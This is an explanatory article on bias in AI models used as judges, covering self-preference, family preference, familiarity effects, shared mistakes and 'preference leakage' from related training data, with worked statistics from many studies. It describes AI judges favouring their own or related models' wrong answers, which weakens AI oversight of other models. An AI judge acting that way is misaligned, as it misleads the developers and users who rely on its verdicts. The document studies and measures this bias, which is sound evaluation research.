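An answer key removes this noise. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and coding tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

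The useful pairs have exactly one right answer. Chen and colleagues call self-preference legitimate if the judge picks its own right answer over a wrong one, and harmful if it picks its own wrong answer over a right one. On MATH500, the legitimate share of self-preference was 96.6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 95.2 percent for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On the other two tasks, their figures ranged from 81 to 89 percent.

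When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same Qwen model still chose its own 86 percent of the time on MATH500 and 73 percent on MMLU. Among the judges tested, stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to stick to the ones they made.

Both results can be true of one judge because they use different denominators. Take 1,000 invented pairs with exactly one right answer, and suppose the judge's own model gave it in 960 of them:

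| | Pairs | Judge picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is right | 960 | 950 |
| Its own answer is wrong | 40 | 34 |

The judge picks its own answer 984 times, and that answer is correct 950 times, so 96.5 percent of its self-preference is legitimate. But those picks include 34 of its 40 wrong answers, a harmful rate of 85 percent. The legitimate share mostly measures how good the model is at math, since a judge that always picked its own answer would still have a share of 96 percent. Only the harmful rate shows how often the judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong.

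Those few pairs matter more for preference data than their number suggests. When a model labels its own responses, the pairs in which another model got the answer right are the ones it could learn something new from. If it marks its own mistake as the chosen response, training reinforces the mistake.

### Testing the judge with another model's mistake

A high harmful rate still doesn't prove that authorship matters. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the solution, and could fall for a wrong answer by anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The right answer it competes against stays the same. For each question they calculate

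Δ = s(judge's own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the right one. If several other models also got the question wrong, the second term averages s over their answers. The average Δ over all such questions is the extra support a wrong answer gets when the judge wrote it. The paper calls this comparison the evaluator-quality baseline.

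On MATH500, for example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54 percent and other models' wrong answers about 34 percent. The difference of about 20 points is the estimate of self-preference. This estimate is uncertain because the model is strong and produced only 20 wrong answers to test.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and 9 datasets. On average, 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference disappeared, and they attribute that portion to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44 percent showed no self-preference or a slight preference for the other models' mistakes. This average is somewhat too high because it counts results below zero as reductions of more than 100 percent. Capping those reductions at 100 percent lowers the average to about 85 percent.

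The average also hides a clear pattern by size. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 judges on MMLU:

| Judge | Average vote for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9 percent | 2.8 points |
| 7B | 52.8 percent | 10.3 points |
| 14B | 60.0 percent | 12.9 points |
| 32B | 67.6 percent | 17.1 points |
| 72B | 62.0 percent | 19.3 points |

The 3B and 72B judges look similar until the baseline is taken into account. The small judge is then just inaccurate, while the large one favors its own mistakes considerably more than the baseline. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points on the same questions. Since developers prefer large models as judges, the low overall average is not very reassuring.

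On news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues found the opposite. They used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse, and GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less support than it gave other models' worse summaries.

Wrong answers aren't necessarily equally bad, and a stronger model's mistake might be more convincing. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this in two tests. One kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the other kept only models of similar accuracy. Both gave consistent but noisier results. The problem is greater for open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. For these, they used a method from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), in which three unrelated models vote on which response is better, so errors those models share could distort the baseline.

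The baseline comparison may also be narrower than a developer needs. If a judge accepts its own mistake and an identical mistake by another model equally often, Δ is zero even though both labels are wrong. If the substitute comes from the judge's own family, the subtraction can also remove from Δ a preference for related models.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

The judges in Chen and colleagues' experiments above gave only a verdict. Harmful self-preference fell when the same models reasoned step by step first, and it fell further with models trained to write long reasoning. Those models had also gone through additional training, so the length of the reasoning wasn't the only difference.

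Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently reduce self-preference once they applied their baseline. It helped some judges, but Qwen models tended to show more self-preference when they reasoned, as did judges overall on MMLU.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60 percent of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45 percent, and that written reasoning lowers these rates to 40 and 20 percent. The judge makes far fewer mistakes, so its labels are better, but the extra support for its own answers has grown from 15 to 20 percentage points. Written reasoning is therefore worth trying for labeling problems with right answers, but a benchmark that ranks the judge's own model against others still needs a separate check for favoritism.

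### Preference for models of the same family

Using a different model as the judge prevents it from favoring its own answers, but the judge may still belong to the same family as the models it evaluates. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference, the extra support that a judge gives to other models of its own family. The judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each compared answers from all four families on 194 prompts, in both orders, and no judge saw text it had written. An answer got 1 point for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order.

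The obvious way to measure favoritism is to compare a judge's average score for its own family's answers with its average for the other three families' answers. The alternative is to compare how different judges score the same family's answers. In a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each family, the first method compares scores along a row and the second compares them down a column.

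| Family | Score from its own family's judge | That judge's average for the other families | Row difference | Average score from the other judges | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges show the same bias by the column difference, though by the row difference the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge impartial. The other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, but they rated Yi's poorly, so the middling score the Yi judge gave its own family's answers was generous by comparison.

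The algebra shows where the row comparison goes wrong. Write the score that judge j gives to family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

The term b(c) is how good all the judges together find family c, and γ(j, c) is judge j's extra support for it. Both average to zero over the four families, and γ also averages to zero over the four judges. For family f, the differences work out to

row difference = 4/3 · [b(f) + γ(f, f)]

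column difference = 4/3 · γ(f, f)

The factor 4/3 appears because the other three entries must average minus one third of the entry for family f. Qwen and Yi have the same bias of 0.076, but quality adds 0.084 to Qwen's row difference and subtracts 0.080 from Yi's, so the row differences are 0.160 and −0.004.

UltraFeedback's ratings can't show whether GPT-4 favored OpenAI's models, because GPT-4 was the only labeler. To test for this, judges from other model families would have to rate the same responses.

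Averaged over the four families, the column difference was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs, but it fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. The judges also changed their verdict in 55 percent of cases when the two answers swapped places, and Gemma did so in 79 percent. Counting these cases as ties hides any family preference in them, so the true effect could be larger.

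The 6.7 points are larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the AlpacaEval top ten that the researchers examined in May 2026. The two scores measure different things, so this doesn't mean that a related judge would reorder that list, but it does suggest that the judge's family can matter as much as the differences people use to rank models.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in models that describe images. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images, then scored their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for how high each judge tended to score and for the general quality of each model's captions, all 12 favored their own. Some models in the LLaVA family also favored each other, and the researchers suspect shared components and training data are the cause.

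### Why recent studies disagree

Three other 2026 studies reached very different conclusions about self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found it in all eight judges tested on medical questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared on average in an experiment on story ideas. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that slightly more judges marked their own answers down than up.

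| Study | What the judges evaluated | Standard of comparison | Result without author labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight answers to a medical question, ranked together | The other judges' ranking of the same answer | All 8 judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average |
| Chae and colleagues | Sets of story elements, with no text written by a model | Scores adjusted for each judge's strictness and each set's quality | No average self-preference after leaving out two weak judges |
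| Yang and colleagues | Pairs of answers that two outside models rated about equal | The judge's own votes on pairs written by other models | 8 judges favored their own answers, 9 disfavored them and 3 were near zero |

Ansari and colleagues used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to a medical search service, and made a column comparison with ranks instead of scores. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most extreme case. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges ranked them at about 4.7. The measure understates self-preference for the best models, whose answers have little room to rise. For example, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did, but about one position was the most it could add because the others already ranked them second on average.

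A judge that disagrees with the others isn't necessarily wrong. If a model's training favors answers that cite treatment guidelines, the model will both write such answers and rank them higher. Whether that ranking is right depends on what physicians think, and the study's physician review was still incomplete. Removing the scoring criteria left the effect almost unchanged at 1.26 positions, so the judges weren't just rewarding answers that fit the rubric. Judges favored answers from their own model family by 1.27 positions, but this average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't isolate family preference.

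Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose from a fixed list of 200 story elements, such as events and characters. Each model chose 30 sets of 20 elements, and then all ten models rated every set on a seven-point scale. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had chosen a set half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its sets highly.

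After adjustment for quality and strictness, the average self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without two that gave nearly every set the same scores. Because leaving out judges after seeing their ratings can bias a result, the researchers also fit a model that kept all ten and allowed the bias to differ between them. They again found no significant average effect. But the judges differed widely, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each one was impartial.

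A bias returned when the researchers added labels saying who had chosen each set. They took sets that a judge had rated about equally and described them either as "your own selection" or as another language model's. Sets labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and the others about 4.5, regardless of who had actually chosen them. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label.

Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite with real model names, which reduced self-preference by 0.09 positions. One possible reason is that the label "your own" identifies an answer as the judge's, while a name does so only if the judge recognizes it as its own. Either way, hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers is sensible but won't remove a bias that comes from the text.

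Yang and colleagues tried to hold quality constant. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer to 100 AlpacaEval prompts from 0 to 10, and only answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. A vote counted only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74 percent of these comparisons. For a baseline, the researchers used pairs of answers by other models and designated one answer in each pair as the target, which LongCat picked 43 percent of the time. The difference of 31 percentage points was the highest in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −23 points, because it picked its own answer 19 percent of the time and the target 42 percent of the time.

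This baseline doesn't account for how much judges in general like a model's style. Because the target in each pair is arbitrary, the baseline mainly reflects how often the judge keeps its verdict when the order of the answers changes. A perfectly consistent judge would pick the target about half the time, whatever style it liked. LongCat could therefore get a high score without favoring itself if it wrote in a style that most judges like, and Claude's low score could mean that its style is less popular. As with the Qwen and Yi judges, checking this requires other judges' votes on the same pairs. A score near zero can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B scored near zero, but it picked the better of two clearly unequal answers only 51 percent of the time.

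The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in four of the judges that favored their own answers. Asking a judge to reason before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Having the judge pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority, reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average. Much of that reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70 percent.

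### Familiar text and shared mistakes

If judges can favor their own answers without seeing a name, something in the answers must be responsible. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favor familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A text's perplexity is 2 if a model gives each token a probability of 50 percent, and 4 if it gives each token 25 percent. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens the model gave a high probability.

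Most of the judges tested chose the answer with lower perplexity more often than people did. For four of the six open models with both kinds of pairs, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. GPT-4, the judge with the largest apparent bias, isn't part of this evidence about what causes the bias, because its perplexity couldn't be calculated.

Awuni and colleagues found that familiarity is also related to family preference. Their judges gave the tokens in answers from related models an average probability of about 50 percent, compared with 25 percent for answers from other families. Adding this difference to their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61 percent. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61 percent of the preference, because models with similar training may assign high probability to the same sentences and also rate them highly, without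 one leading to the other. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

Familiarity could explain why the results for the medical answers and the story elements differ, since the medical judges read text in each model's own style, while the story judges read sentences that none of them had written. But the tasks and statistical adjustments also differ, so this evidence is only suggestive.

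*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that familiarity fully explains self-preference. It compares texts that a judge finds about equally predictable, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable texts, the ratio was still 1.48 for coding tasks, though only 1.03 for health questions. Self-preference was stronger when the judge identified the text as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on the coding tasks. This somewhat supports the older self-recognition account, but the same features of a text might lead a judge both to identify it as its own and to rate it highly.

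Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point to shared mistakes instead of style as a reason a judge favors answers from similar models. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will accept that model's wrong answer as correct, however it is worded. They measure this similarity by comparing the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often agree simply because both are right, so their formula, which has the same form as Cohen's κ, subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

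Nine judges then marked written answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent.

Judges generally gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects ability, since accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so a strong judge from another developer may still accept many of the same wrong answers.

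## Testing a trained model with a judge related to its data

A judge that favors text like its own could also favor another developer's model if that model was trained on the judge's answers or labels. UltraFeedback is a good case for checking this because GPT-4 labeled the data and then scored the models that Cui and colleagues trained on it.

### GPT-4 grades models trained on its labels

Cui and colleagues used UltraRM, one of the reward models they had trained on UltraFeedback, to improve their LLaMA-based chat model UltraLM 13B in two ways.

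UltraFeedback first tested best-of-n sampling on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared UltraLM's answers with those of text-davinci-003. With one answer per prompt, UltraLM had a win rate of 76.5 percent. Picking the better of two answers by UltraRM's score raised it to 84.6 percent, and picking the best of 16 raised it to 91.5 percent.

UltraRM learned partly from GPT-4's scores, so it tends to pick the answer GPT-4 would rate highest, and GPT-4 then confirms the choice. The increase shows that UltraRM can predict GPT-4's judgments on new prompts. The same increase could appear whether GPT-4 was rewarding better answers or only longer ones.

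They also trained UltraLM with PPO, using UltraRM's scores as the reward. GPT-4 again judged the results:

| Test | Opponent | UltraLM win rate | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | text-davinci-003 | 80.7 percent | 86.3 percent |
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.9 percent | 57.8 percent |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.2 percent | 64.9 percent |
| Average | | 52.9 percent | 69.7 percent |

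On question-answering and multiple-choice tests that need no judge, the average rose only from 63.3 to 64.3. Preference training mostly changes how a model answers and adds little knowledge, so this small rise is consistent with the larger gains. However, the evidence for a large improvement depends on the judge.

To check GPT-4's verdicts, Cui and colleagues used the student annotators from their agreement study and a second AI judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They left out pairs on which all three students gave different verdicts, which left 266. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer from the model trained with UltraFeedback:

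| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9 percent | 57.1 percent | 61.0 percent | 67.3 percent |
| Claude 3 | 95.1 percent | 59.6 percent | 73.5 percent | 76.1 percent |
| Majority of the students | 78.5 percent | 68.1 percent | 46.3 percent | 64.3 percent |

The average win rate is only 3 points higher with GPT-4 as judge than with the students, and the students' more frequent ties explain much of the difference. If a tie counts as half a win, the averages are 71.7 percent for GPT-4 and 70.5 percent for the students. The gaps on individual tests are much larger, but GPT-4's judgments gave a higher win rate than the students' on UltraChat and a lower one on Evol-Instruct. A general bias toward models trained on its labels should have raised both results. With fewer than 100 pairs per test, each result has a margin of error of about 10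 points.

Claude 3, which was not used to make UltraFeedback, gave the most favorable judgments. Anyone who compared GPT-4 only with Claude would conclude that GPT-4 rated a model trained on GPT-4's own labels too low.

But Claude's figures probably don't come from the same pairs. The percentages for GPT-4 and the students fit 93, 91 and 82 pairs, 266 in total. Claude declared 1.4 percent of the Evol-Instruct pairs ties, which is impossible with 91 pairs, since one tie would be 1.1 percent and two would be 2.2. All its Evol-Instruct figures fit 218 pairs, as do GPT-4's results in the earlier PPO table, so Claude may have judged the full test. Claude's average of 76.1 percent is still higher than GPT-4's 69.7 percent on the full tests.

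These results don't rule out favoritism by GPT-4 because, as in *AlpacaFarm*, the opponents were OpenAI models too. Measuring the effect of the training data requires a second model trained on data from a different source, and judges related to each source.

### The preference leakage experiment

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, ran such a comparison. Li and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Preference leakage is their name for inflated scores that a trained model receives because its evaluator is related to the model that produced its training data. They define three kinds of relation:

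- **Same model:** one model produces the training data and evaluates the result.
- **Inheritance:** one of the two models is a fine-tuned version of the other or learned from its output.
- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes from one line of models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then used SFT to train Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, which gave six student models. They started from versions of both models without chat training, because chat training might already have included another model's text.

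Students with the same base model but different teachers then answered the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard prompts. Both teachers judged each pair of answers. The experiment took only the prompts from UltraFeedback, not its responses or GPT-4's labels, so the related model was the generator rather than the labeler.

### What the leakage score means

Call the two students A and B, and call their teachers judge A and judge B. For student A, the calculation compares the win rates it gets from the two judges:

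(win rate from judge A − win rate from judge B) / (win rate from judge A + win rate from judge B)

The same calculation for student B puts judge B first. The leakage score is the average of the two results.

Suppose judge A gives student A a win rate of 60 percent and judge B gives it 40 percent. If there are no ties, student B gets 40 percent from judge A and 60 percent from judge B. Both fractions are 20/100, so the leakage score is 20 percent.

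The most quoted result is 23.6 percent. If the related judge's win rate is r times the other judge's, the fraction is (r − 1)/(r + 1), and solving for r gives

r = (1 + 0.236) / (1 − 0.236) ≈ 1.62

A student's win rate is therefore about 1.6 times as high with the related judge as with the other. If two students are equally good, each wins about 62 percent of the time when its own teacher judges and 38 percent when the other teacher does.

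The score of 23.6 percent combines the biases of two judges, so the error on a leaderboard with one judge would usually be smaller. If the fair result is 50 percent and both judges are equally biased, each adds about 12 points to its own student's win rate.

The score also grows when one student is much stronger. Without ties, it equals

g / (4a(1 − a))

where g is the gap between the win rates that the two judges give a student, and a is their average. A gap of 10 points gives a score of 10 percent when the students are evenly matched. If one student wins 80 percent of the time on average, the same gap gives 15.6 percent.

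Both judges read the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a positive score by itself. However, a judge's taste can produce one, which would be treated as leakage even if people agreed with the judge.

### Results depend on the pair of judges

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for six pairs of teachers in total. These are the scores averaged over the two benchmarks:

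| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 percent | 27.9 percent |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 percent | 21.9 percent |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 percent | 14.8 percent |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 percent | 11.7 percent |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 percent | 0.9 percent |

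The average score over the six pairs is about 10 percent for Mistral and 13 percent for Qwen. To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the highest Mistral score, so the results of those tests are probably higher than a typical pair of judges would give.

Gemini may be responsible for most of the effect. If two judges' biases simply add together, the Mistral scores for the three original teachers imply a bias of about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. A check with human annotators on 100 AlpacaEval questions gave the same order, with Gemini favoring its students most and Llama least. The Claude pairs fit this explanation less well, because Claude's score with GPT-4o is nearly as high as its score with Gemini.

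The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't prove that either judge is impartial. If both reward the same style, each will favor the other's student as much as its own, and the score will be zero.

Repeating the main Arena-Hard comparison three times gave nearly the same score, but rewriting the judges' instructions raised the score from 28.7 to 38.7 percent. On AlpacaEval, new instructions lowered the score from 18.4 to 16.5 percent. Small differences between the further tests may therefore not be meaningful.

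Smaller students tended to have slightly higher scores. Among Llama 3 students, the score fell from 26.8 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23.4 percent at 8 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn recurring features, such as formatting. For a Qwen 3 student, the score was 32.1 percent in Chinese and 25.7 percent in English.

### How close the relation has to be

| Relation | How Li and colleagues tested it | Leakage score | Related judge's win rate compared with the other's |
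|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the data and judged | 23.6 percent | 1.62 times |
| Inheritance, same prompts | Their students wrote the data for new students | 19.3 percent | 1.48 times |
| Inheritance, different prompts | The same, with other UltraFeedback prompts | 22.3 percent | 1.57 times |
| Same family and series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9 percent | 1.20 times |
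| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8 percent | 1.06 times |

In the inheritance experiments, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the data for another Mistral model, and the advantage with the original judges hardly shrank. This has the most important practical consequence, because a developer could use data written entirely by a small open model and GPT-4o could still favor the resulting model when used as the evaluator. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes training on another model's output as a main source of hidden dependence between models.

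Small judges trained on a stronger model's evaluations can also learn to favor that model's responses, as Liu, Li and colleagues describe in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Choosing a judge from a different developer may therefore not help if that judge was trained on evaluations by the same model that produced the tested model's training data.

The score for judges of the same family and series is similar to the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found, even though the judges in that study read answers written directly by related models. The score for older judges may be lower because GPT-3.5 Turbo has different preferences from GPT-4o, or because it is a less reliable judge. Unreliability would lower the score because two judges that chose at random would score about zero.

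Li and colleagues also mixed the related model's answers with human-written data or UltraFeedback's original responses. The score rose with the related model's share of the data, and they found no share below which leakage disappeared.

### Labels leak less than written answers

The students in the results above learned to imitate their teachers' answers. One of the further tests is closer to how UltraFeedback's labels are used. Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini each choose between two responses to UltraFeedback prompts and used their choices for DPO. For comparison, they also put four of a teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, without training on that teacher's data.

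| What the related model provided | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for SFT | 28.7 percent | 18.4 percent | 23.6 percent |
| Labels for DPO | 7.7 percent | 2.7 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Four example answers in the prompt | −4.2 percent | −1.1 percent | −2.7 percent |

For preference datasets, 5.2 percent is the more relevant figure, because here the related model acts only as a labeler.

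Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to DPO itself, which they say is less prone to memorizing training data. Their experiment can't confirm this because it changed both the training method and what the related model was used for. Using DPO with chosen responses written by the judge would help separate the two explanations.

The DPO result is also uncertain. Li and colleagues give no confidence interval for it, and the −2.7 percent in the last row suggests scores of a few percent can arise by chance. If the 5.2 percent is accurate and the students are evenly matched, the judges' win rates would be about 52.6 and 47.4 percent, so each judge would add less than 3 points to its own student's result. A bias of that size would explain only a small part of UltraLM's average gain of 16.8 points after PPO, as judged by GPT-4. But PPO and best-of-16 sampling may exploit a judge's preferences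 more than DPO did in this test.

Many projects, such as Zephyr, use related models as both generator and labeler. Leakage in such a project could be well above 5.2 percent, although no experiment here measures the combined effect of the two roles.

### Judges respond to style without recognizing their students

Self-recognition, one proposed cause of self-preference, does not seem to explain preference leakage. Li and colleagues asked the judges whether an answer came from a model trained on their data, and GPT-4o was right 41.0 percent of the time, Gemini 53.2 percent and Llama 41.8 percent. When shown two answers and asked which came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52.0 percent of the time, Gemini 44.2 percent and Llama 29.8 percent. Llama's 29.8 percent is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it may have detected a difference between the answers but picked the wrong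 one as its student's.

The answers did contain recognizable traces of their teachers. BERT, a much smaller language model, learned to identify which of three students had written an answer and was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) also presents a method for identifying a student's teacher from its output. Such methods could help trace training data when a developer doesn't disclose its source.

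To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had Qwen 3 8B rewrite the students' answers before they were judged. They told it to keep the meaning but remove one kind of feature at a time. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers that the judges saw | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 percent | 18.8 percent | 2.3 percent |
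| Style removed | 9.0 percent | 14.6 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Format removed | 9.8 percent | 14.5 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Wording changed | 11.2 percent | 18.2 percent | 2.4 percent |

Removing style or format cut the score nearly in half for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only by about a quarter for Llama and Gemini. Some of this reduction may come from the rewriting itself, since any rewrite by Qwen makes the two students sound more alike. A better test would include answers that Qwen rewrote without being told to remove anything. It would also remove all three features at once, to see how much leakage remained.

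Leakage also varied with the kind of question. It was lowest on mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and higher on writing and programming. When Li and colleagues sorted the judges' reasons by topic, they found more leakage in judgments about fairness than in judgments about completeness. They write in one sentence that leakage is greater for objective questions, but this contradicts their results and is probably a slip.

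### Can a correction remove the bias?

Li and colleagues tested five corrections on pairs that people had already judged, with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured "error bias", which compares the judge's two kinds of mistakes:

error bias = share of the other model's wins that the judge gives to the favored model − share of the favored model's wins that the judge gives to the other model

Suppose people preferred the other model's answer in 200 pairs, and the judge picked the favored model in 60 of them, or 30 percent. People preferred the favored model in another 100 pairs, and the judge disagreed in 12 of those, or 12 percent. The error bias is 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points, close to what Li and colleagues found without correction.

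| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Have the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Subtract one average bias from all verdicts | 20.7 |
| Estimate the bias from similar examples and subtract it (contextual calibration) | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration made a large difference. It needs a separate set of examples similar to the ones being judged, which can be hard to collect for a new kind of task. Paraphrasing didn't help, even though rewriting the answers reduced leakage in the previous experiment. The evidence for rewriting as a correction is therefore mixed, though the two tests used different models, data and measures.

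A lower error bias doesn't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. A judge that flipped a coin would make both kinds of mistakes equally often, so its error bias would be about zero. Li and colleagues don't report how the corrections affected overall agreement with people.

The result may also partly reflect ordinary self-preference rather than leakage. The paper's main text says that one answer in each pair came from a student of OpenAI's models, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and its appendix says that the other came from GPT-4. If so, the judge was choosing between its own answer and a student's.

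### Weak evidence from real leaderboards

Li and colleagues also looked for leakage in published rankings by comparing the positions of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2 and in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than in Chatbot Arena, and the GPT-4 version that served as the judge ranked one place higher.

A total shift of four places for three models is very little evidence. Li and colleagues don't report how far unrelated models moved, so a shift of one or two places could be normal. They also give no separate result for WizardLM 13B, which is on the list and was also trained on text from OpenAI models. A shift could also have other causes, such as differences between AlpacaEval's prompts and those people type into Chatbot Arena.

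### Later tests

The closest later test is a small study by DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 examples of feedback for dental hygiene students, then trained versions of both Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 of these examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the trained models' answers to 200 new cases on seven measures.

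DeShong and colleagues expected Claude's scores to rise relative to GPT's as training data increased if Claude favored models trained on its text. Of the 14 comparisons (seven measures for each of two models), three changed significantly in the expected direction and six in the opposite direction. No measure changed as expected in both models. On correctness, for example, the amount by which Claude's score exceeded GPT's grew from 0.06 to 0.17 for Qwen but shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 for Granite, on a scale from 0 to 1.

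This is weak evidence against leakage. Claude wrote all the training data at every training-set size, so the students may have learned its style from the first 1,000 examples. Leakage would then give them a constant advantage, which could not be distinguished from a difference in strictness between the two judges. DeShong and colleagues trained each version only once and had no expert grades to show which judge was right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is also a newer version of the model that wrote the data. Li and colleagues found much lower leakage scores for that relation than when the same model wrote the data and judged the results.

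Other studies changed the judge after training or tuning to see whether their conclusions held. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) first used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to compare several training methods. When GPT-4.1 scored the same responses, the best method still ranked first on all four benchmarks. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) had a more obvious risk of bias because it used Llama 3.3 both to improve prompts and to score the results. Its method still beat a competing one under judges from other model families. That experiment tuned prompts rather than training a model, but it shows that an improvement can be real even when the judge is related.

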